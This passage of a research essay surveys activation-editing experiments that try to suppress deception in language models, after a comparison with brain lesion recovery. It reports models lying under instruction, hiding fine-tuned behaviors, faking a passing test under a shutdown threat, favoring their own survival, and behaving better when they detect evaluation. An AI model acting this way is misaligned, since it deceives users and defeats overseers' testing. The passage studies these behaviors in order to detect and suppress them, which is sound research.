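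Slower recovery can involve rerouted connections. *Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control through regionalized functional circuit formation* examines rats that had regained some ability to grasp after a stroke. Nerve fibers from the undamaged hemisphere had rerouted to the side of the body that the stroke had weakened. When the researchers silenced the neurons these fibers came from, the rats grasped less successfully. Silencing didn't have this effect in rats that hadn't had a stroke.

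This is strong evidence of compensation, because the rats' recovery depended on the changed part. It is only partial evidence against Makin and Krakauer, because the rerouted fibers came from an area that already controlled a forepaw. The cortex was performing an existing function through different connections. Both sides can accept that connections change after an injury and still disagree about whether an area ever acquires a new function.

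A similar question is open for the refusals that returned when Glass and colleagues fine-tuned their edited models.

### Where brains and language models differ

Some of these findings have close counterparts in language models, but the comparison breaks down wherever recovery depends on the brain changing over time.

| Finding in brains | Closest counterpart in a language model | Main difference |
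|---|---|---|
| Losing both eye-movement areas causes a lasting deficit, but losing one doesn't | Removing a component together with its backup heads | Backup heads respond within one forward pass, while the remaining brain area needs time |
| Silencing Nif disrupts HVC | An edit creates unnatural activations that later layers handle badly | The disruption doesn't fade while the weights are frozen |
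| HVC recovers without practice | None while the weights are frozen | Training lowers errors on examples and has no target for activity |
| Monkeys' decisions recover while LIP stays silent | A steered model corrects itself within an answer | The model keeps nothing from earlier, separate prompts |
| Mice use another circuit when V1 stays silent | A model relearns a function during further training | Mice return to V1 within a day, while a model keeps the change until someone trains it again |

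An activation edit in a frozen model is like acute inactivation in a brain that never adapts. The model responds to its thousandth edited prompt exactly as it would have if that prompt had come first. Quintana's comparison between silencing V1 on some trials and on all trials would therefore show no difference if repeated with an edit in a frozen model, provided each trial was a separate conversation. If an edit harms an unrelated ability, the harm will last until the edit is removed.

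The closest thing to homeostasis in a frozen transformer is normalization, but it acts immediately and leaves no lasting change. It also restores only the overall strength of activity, whereas HVC recovered its pattern of activity too.

Off-target effects can make acute inactivation overstate an area's role, as happened with Nif, while self-repair makes ablation understate a component's role. The equation for the measured deficit covers both cases. Suppose a component contributes 1.0 to a logit, removing it breaks something downstream that was worth 0.2, and later components restore 0.7. The logit then falls by 0.5, half the component's own contribution. If removing it had broken something worth 1.5 and nothing had compensated, the logit would have fallen by 2.5. These amounts change over hours and days in a brain, but a frozen model gives the same result for a given prompt each time, so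 researchers can't separate the damage from the repair by waiting.

AI researchers can find out in other ways, by holding chosen components at their original values, which is impossible in a brain, and by choosing what replaces a deleted signal. In the HVC example, replacing Nif's input with zero leaves the neuron with 8 when it needs 10 to fire. Replacing it with Nif's average of 4 keeps the neuron firing. A component that only provides a steady background signal should therefore matter a lot under zero ablation and very little under mean ablation. A component that carries information specific to the input should matter under both, unless something compensates for it.

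An edit that stays in place while training continues is the counterpart of a chronic lesion. Training can repair the damage the edit causes, but it can also bring back the behavior the edit was meant to remove. Unlike the homeostatic rule, training responds to errors on particular examples, so an ability that those examples never use may stay damaged. In preventative steering, training adapts to an added vector and can overshoot, and the overshoot appears once the vector is removed. Similarly, an HVC neuron that had lowered its threshold to 8 would be too easily excited if Nif's input came back.

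The birds recovered their songs without rehearsing them, which suggests that Nif had never stored the song. Hazardous knowledge likewise returned in neural networks after fine-tuning on unrelated examples. If a suppressed behavior comes back after training that never exercised it, the edit probably blocked the behavior without removing what produced it.

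## Suppressing deception: what the experiments show

Several teams have tried to suppress deception in language models by editing activations without changing the weights. Some edits worked well, and others had almost no effect. None of the teams ran the freezing test, which would show directly whether later components compensated. But they left those components free to respond, so their results already include the effect of any self-repair. Comparing the experiments also helps explain why some edits failed.

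### What counts as deception

The experiments measure quite different behaviors:

- Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts it knew, and counted wrong answers as lies.
- Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3-4B a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden. If a user asked for the word and the model didn't reveal it, the answer counted as deceptive.
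- DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, had models play a game in which the leader of a hidden team can win by lying about its team.
- Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, told a model that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and instructed it to deflect questions. Leaving out the mistake counted as dishonest.

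Keeping a secret word is closer to discretion than to deception. An edit could also score well on that test, or on a test of instructed lying, by making the model worse at following instructions.

Herbster and colleagues also used MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model states under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), it has more than 1,500 examples in six categories, including inventing statistics and defending an earlier falsehood. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that MASK's labels often disagree with those of a rater model that sees the whole conversation, and that the rater labels many answers as lies that MASK labels honest. The paper considers this less of a problem when comparing how often different models lie. A large difference between a steered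 and an unsteered model is therefore more trustworthy than either score alone.

### Steering a model toward honesty

Herbster and colleagues built their honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B answered the same question under an honest and a dishonest instruction. They trained a linear probe to separate the two sets of answers, then steered along the probe's direction. Let ρ be the amount of that direction in a token's activation, and m the probe's threshold between dishonest and honest. They compared three ways of steering:

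- Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering moves every token with ρ below m to one chosen value on the honest side.
- Mirror steering adds 2α(m − ρ) to every token with ρ below m, where α is the steering strength.

With mirror steering at α = 1, a token 3 units below the threshold moves to 3 units above it. At α = 4, the strength the researchers chose, the same token moves to 21 units above, while a token only 0.1 units below moves to 0.7 units above.

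Another language model scored the answers to 112 new scenarios from 0 to 100:

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty, steering prompt and answer | Honesty, steering answer only | Coherence, steering prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest instruction, no steering | 93 | 93 | 95 |
| Dishonest instruction, no steering | 24 | 24 | 94 |
| Dishonest instruction, fixed steering | 75 | 38 | 89 |
| Dishonest instruction, target steering | 77 | 42 | 87 |
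| Dishonest instruction, mirror steering | 62 | 42 | 89 |

Target steering recovered 53 of the 69 points lost to the dishonest instruction, but it took a very strong edit, with a target value 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. That standard deviation was calculated from whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens. The edit may have had to be this strong because later layers were counteracting it, or because one direction at one layer has limited influence on the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

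Steering only the answer leaves the dishonest instruction unedited in the prompt, where later attention heads can still attend to it. The two honesty columns probably differ because the edit missed this copy of the instruction.

Huan and colleagues found that a model can start computing a lie before it writes anything. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia, its middle layers already predicted "Sydney" or "Melbourne" at the formatting tokens just before the answer. The model often answered truthfully when they zeroed the MLP outputs at those tokens in a few neighboring layers within roughly the first 15. An edit that starts at the first word of the answer misses much of this computation.

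### Honesty in new situations

The honesty direction also worked in situations that Herbster and colleagues hadn't used to build it:

| Test of Llama-3.3-70B | No steering | Target steering | Mirror steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us games won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MASK honesty score after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

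Among Us is a game in which impostors try to pass as ordinary crewmates. The researchers steered only the two impostors, so the crewmates should win more often if the impostors become more honest. Lying helps the impostors win, but nobody instructs them to lie, which makes it less likely that the direction only affects how a model follows an instruction to deceive.

But impostors also lose if steering makes them play badly. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred the target-steered Llama model's answers to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The figure for mirror steering was about 42%, so its rise in crewmate wins from 49% to 80% is probably better evidence of honesty than target steering's rise to 95%. Damage can't explain the whole effect, because crewmates also won more often when the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3.6-27B,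 where target steering preserved general ability.

Honesty steering also helped uncover behaviors that models had learned to hide. In AuditBench, an investigator model questions models fine-tuned to have a hidden behavior and not to admit it. With target or mirror steering, the investigator found the behavior about 80–90% of the time, compared with about 40% using the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool.

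In AuditBench and in the last row of the table, the researchers took the direction from the original model and applied it to fine-tuned versions, where it still worked. This is an easier test than the one in which Glass and colleagues saw refusals return. Glass and colleagues had their edit in place during training, so the training could compensate for it, whereas Herbster and colleagues applied theirs only after fine-tuning had finished.

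### What happens after the edit

Huan and colleagues also zeroed attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, testing it on questions that it normally answered correctly but almost always lied about when instructed to. Zeroing 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced lying to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes. They chose the heads with a greedy search for those that reduced lying most. If they chose each head with the earlier ones already zeroed, as greedy searches usually do, the search could also have found backup heads as they became important.

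Some of these heads may carry the instruction to lie. At around layers 11 and 12, the formatting tokens before the answer attend to words such as "lie", and blocking that attention disrupts lying. Removing such heads might do little to stop a model from lying for other reasons, although the researchers report that the deletion also reduced deception in longer conversations.

Steering the same model instead raised its honesty rate under an instruction to lie from 20% to 60%. Steering also moved the activations for lies partway toward those for true answers, and the activations kept moving in that direction in later layers that received no steering. If those layers had been restoring the lie, the activations should have moved back.

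This plot is one of the few downstream measurements in a study of deception, and it doesn't support the idea that the network compensates. But it shows only the two directions along which the activations vary most, so it could miss a change along another direction. It also can't explain why about 40% of the answers were still untrue.

### Honesty over several turns

The closest thing to a durability test is a set of 20 conversations in which Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B throughout. The model played an agent responsible for a failure with several parts, such as publishing a working access key for a cloud account. Its instructions were to admit as little as possible. In each of five turns, a simulated user asked about a different part of the failure and pressed further if the model left something out.

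With all three kinds of steering, the model stayed honest and closely matched an unsteered model instructed to be honest. The steered model repeated itself most with fixed steering and least with mirror steering.

This is encouraging because, of the models McKenzie and colleagues steered off topic, Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself most often. An admission conflicts with the model's instructions, which could have prompted a retraction. The deception experiment didn't include a count of retractions, but frequent retractions should have lowered the honesty scores.

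Five turns is still a short conversation. The model's earlier admissions also remain in the text and probably make further admissions more likely. A harder test would put an earlier lie in the conversation and measure whether the steered model corrects it. Some scenarios were also based on famous scandals, such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which were probably in the model's training data.

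### Ten features in Qwen3-4B

Lim and colleagues completely suppressed deception on their test, using features from transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, which lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence features in the next. Starting from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", they followed these connections by hand and kept features that changed whether the model revealed the secret word. They found 112 such features and tested the ten that appeared most often across 100 prompts.

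Suppressing these ten features made the model reveal the word on every prompt where it had previously kept it secret. Amplifying them made it hide the word on 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word on 50% of the prompts where it had kept it secret.

The strength of the edits may explain this odd result. If a feature's activation is x, the paper's formulas give x − 5x = −4x for suppression and x + 5x = 6x for amplification. Suppression therefore reversed the features and made them four times as strong, which probably never happens in normal use. Both edits could have disrupted whatever normally keeps the word secret. Amplifying features about secrecy could also have made the model discuss the secret and repeat the word while doing so. The researchers tested only one strength, so they couldn't tell whether a smaller increase would have made the model more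 secretive.

Compensation could in principle produce the same result, if later components counteracted the amplified features. The experiment didn't measure later components under steering, and oversteering is a simpler explanation.

The controls leave a similar doubt. Suppressing two features together, labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", removed all the deception. Suppressing pairs chosen from the other eight features removed 45.8% of it on average. The researchers had already linked all ten features to deception, so the comparison shows that some matter more than others, but not how often the model would reveal the word after an equally strong edit to unrelated features.

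### Features with the wrong labels

DeLeeuw and colleagues had much less success suppressing deception in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave each model an invented transcript of a game based on the party game Secret Hitler, ending with the other players asking which team the model belonged to. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

The steering experiments used a version in which the teams were snails and slugs. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 SAE latents whose labels or topics seemed relevant to deception. Another language model typically writes such labels from texts that activate the latent. Turning down the latents labeled as deception never made the model tell the truth, though sometimes the lie changed form. Turning three latents down together occasionally stopped the lie but badly damaged the answer.

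The tool could suppress other things. Turning down latents about bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas. The labels were also poor guides to what the latents did. For example, turning up a latent labeled as linking words in formal declarations led to guilty confessions.

The most likely explanation is that the labels were wrong. DeLeeuw and colleagues examined SAE latents for Google's Gemma models and found that most of those labeled as deception were inactive during the lies. Turning down an inactive latent removes nothing, so later layers would have nothing to compensate for. The steering experiment used a Llama model, however, and some of its latents may have been active.

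Missed copies are also plausible, because the researchers mostly changed one latent at a time.

Compensation is harder to rule out without measuring later layers, but it is a less likely explanation because honesty steering worked on the same model. Herbster and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B more honest in Among Us, another game in which lying helps a player win. They built their steering direction from the model's own honest and dishonest answers rather than from labels. The games and edit strengths differed, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it shows that this model doesn't restore deception after every edit.

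*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with labels. Steering GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy-related latents made it about as aware of being evaluated as steering it with scheming-related latents did. Researchers who tested only the scheming latents might have concluded that scheming in particular causes this awareness.

### Directions that predict cheating

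A direction can predict a behavior well without causing it. One example comes from an informal experiment on the small model Gemma-2-2B. The prompt described seven failed attempts at a coding task and threatened to shut the model down if the eighth failed. The prompt also offered a forbidden way to fake a pass, which the model used about a quarter of the time in the main version.

Probes trained on the model's answers separated cheating from honest answers well within each version of the task. Subtracting the probes' directions while the model wrote new answers changed the cheating rate by no more than 10 percentage points in five of six comparisons. Each condition had only 30 to 50 answers, so an effect of 20 points could easily have gone undetected in a single comparison.

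The experimenter built another direction from pairs of stories about authorized and unauthorized actions by AI agents. Steering against it did reduce cheating, by 5 to 45 points in seven of nine tests. The model therefore doesn't restore cheating after every edit, which suggests that the probes had found directions that predict cheating but don't cause it. The probes may have picked up traces of cheating in the answer, which would appear only after the model had decided to cheat.

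*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found that adding a direction that detects a concept can systematically suppress that concept. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small suggests how this could happen, since its activity would predict repetition even though its output makes repetition less likely. Likewise, if a model had a component that became active when a lie was likely and reduced the chance of lying, someone using a probe could mistake it for a cause of lying, and deleting it would produce more lies.

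In the Gemma experiment, removing an SAE feature linked to cheating and adding more of it also both increased cheating by about 25 points. As in Qwen3-4B, opposite edits had the same effect, which is more consistent with general disruption than with a feature that controls the behavior.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model is honest only because it detects a test, an edit that seems to remove deception may fail in ordinary use. Developers check for this by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and measuring whether the model behaves worse.

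Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's testing published in 2025, describes such experiments. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model less often mentioned being tested and sometimes gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a later commentary, puts the increase in misaligned behavior at 0% to 8%. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models. The SAE features Anthropic had identified explained only a small part of the variation in its behavior.

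In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a more detailed experiment on an early version of the model. The researchers built steering vectors for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and changes in behavior when observed. They steered against each vector at every layer, with a strength of 0.1 times the typical size of an activation in the middle layer. This was about the strongest edit that didn't noticeably increase strange outputs. For comparison, they also steered with vectors built from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

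Suppressing evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behavior. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception toward users rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. So the model's honesty didn't seem to depend much on recognizing a test. But the edit may have left some awareness in place, and the researchers couldn't strengthen the edit much without damaging the output.

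### Refusal as a side effect

A neuron-level study suggests another explanation for the increase in misuse. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity changed when a reasoning model wrote that it was being tested. They fixed these neurons at their average activation from other parts of the reasoning, a form of mean ablation. Before the edit, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Ablating 5,000 neurons cut that share to at most 1.4%.

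The edit also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests. Even on questions where the model never mentioned a test, editing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Editing the same number of other neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

When the researchers projected the refusal direction out of the edit's change to each MLP layer's output, about half of the lost refusals came back, and mentions of tests stayed rare. The missing statements about tests explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. The rest came from weaker internal awareness or from other effects of the edit.

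Some of Mythos Preview's extra cooperation with misuse could have the same cause. Anthropic's vectors may have weakened refusal directly, and refusal matters more for misuse than for deception. Nobody has tested this, and Feng and colleagues studied the side effect only in QwQ-32B.

Feng and colleagues also trained a separate probe to detect evaluation awareness near the end of the network. Its score fell after the edit even when the text stayed the same, so later layers hadn't fully restored the signal. But editing random neurons also lowered the score. In a test before the model had written anything, editing the selected neurons lowered it by 1.98, and editing random ones lowered it by 1.07. The selected neurons were spread over many layers, so this experiment can't show how much later layers might restore after an edit at a single layer.

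Two other experiments show how hard it is to interpret an edit that has little effect. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed how often it favored its own survival. But only 0.8% of its unedited answers contained words suggesting awareness, so there was little to suppress. Increasing awareness did lower the self-preservation rate, from 56.7% to 39.9%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a particular marker more often when it seems to be in a test. Telling the model that it wasn't being tested almost eliminated the marker, while steering worked less well. Since the model could change its behavior, steering's weaker effect doesn't by itself mean that the network resists the change.

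The problem may matter more as models improve. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

### A test of durability

A good durability test would begin with an edit that already works, such as honesty steering in Llama-3.3-70B. Researchers would compare the edited model with an unedited one, one steered along random directions with equal strength, and one that is only told to be honest. They would sort answers into honest, deceptive and neither, so that refusals and nonsense don't count as honesty, and people would check a sample of the labels. They would need about 700 independent conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deception from 10% to 15%.

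The researchers would use one set of scenarios to choose which layer to edit and another to test the edit. They would test it at several strengths, from one that has almost no effect to one that makes the model start failing ordinary tasks. If deception falls and then rises again as those failures increase, the edit is probably too strong.

Yes-or-no questions would make it easier to search for backup components. If a model has missed a security flaw and a user asks whether it missed anything, the researchers can compare the logits for "yes" and "no". They couldn't freeze every later component, because honesty steering also depends on later layers to turn the added direction into an honest answer.

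The researchers could instead adapt the method that Gong and colleagues used to find backup heads. They would ablate each component after the edit, with the edit off and with it on, to find those that support the deceptive answer much more when the edit is on. They would then test the edited model on new questions with those components frozen at their outputs from the unedited run. If the model became more honest, those components had been compensating. Freezing similar components chosen at random would provide a control. The researchers could then add the compensating components to the edit and repeat the search, because removing one set of backups may reveal another.

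A test with long conversations would keep the edit on for at least 50 turns. The instructions would repeatedly tell the model to hide something, and some conversations would include an earlier lie that appears to be the model's own. The researchers would count retractions as well as lies. If honesty declined, they could replace the conversation history with neutral text of the same length and ask the last question again. If the model then answered honestly, something in the history had weakened the edit's effect.

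If the researchers built the direction from instructed lies, they would test it on other kinds of deception, such as omissions, invented statistics, and deception in sales conversations and games, without adjusting its strength. Some scenarios should look like ordinary use. In others, they could suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated while preserving refusal, to check that the model isn't honest only because it recognizes a test.

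The researchers would further train one copy of the model with the edit on and another with it off, then test both with the edit on. They would also train a third copy, never edited, on the same data to measure how much deception the training adds. They would repeat this at several learning rates, with deceptive examples making up 0%, 0.1% or 1% of the training data, because small amounts of relevant data can restore a suppressed behavior. If deception returned mainly in the copy trained with the edit on, that copy probably learned to compensate for the edit. If it returned equally in the first two copies, the training may have changed the model so much that the old direction no longer worked. The researchers could test this by computing a new direction from the trained model.
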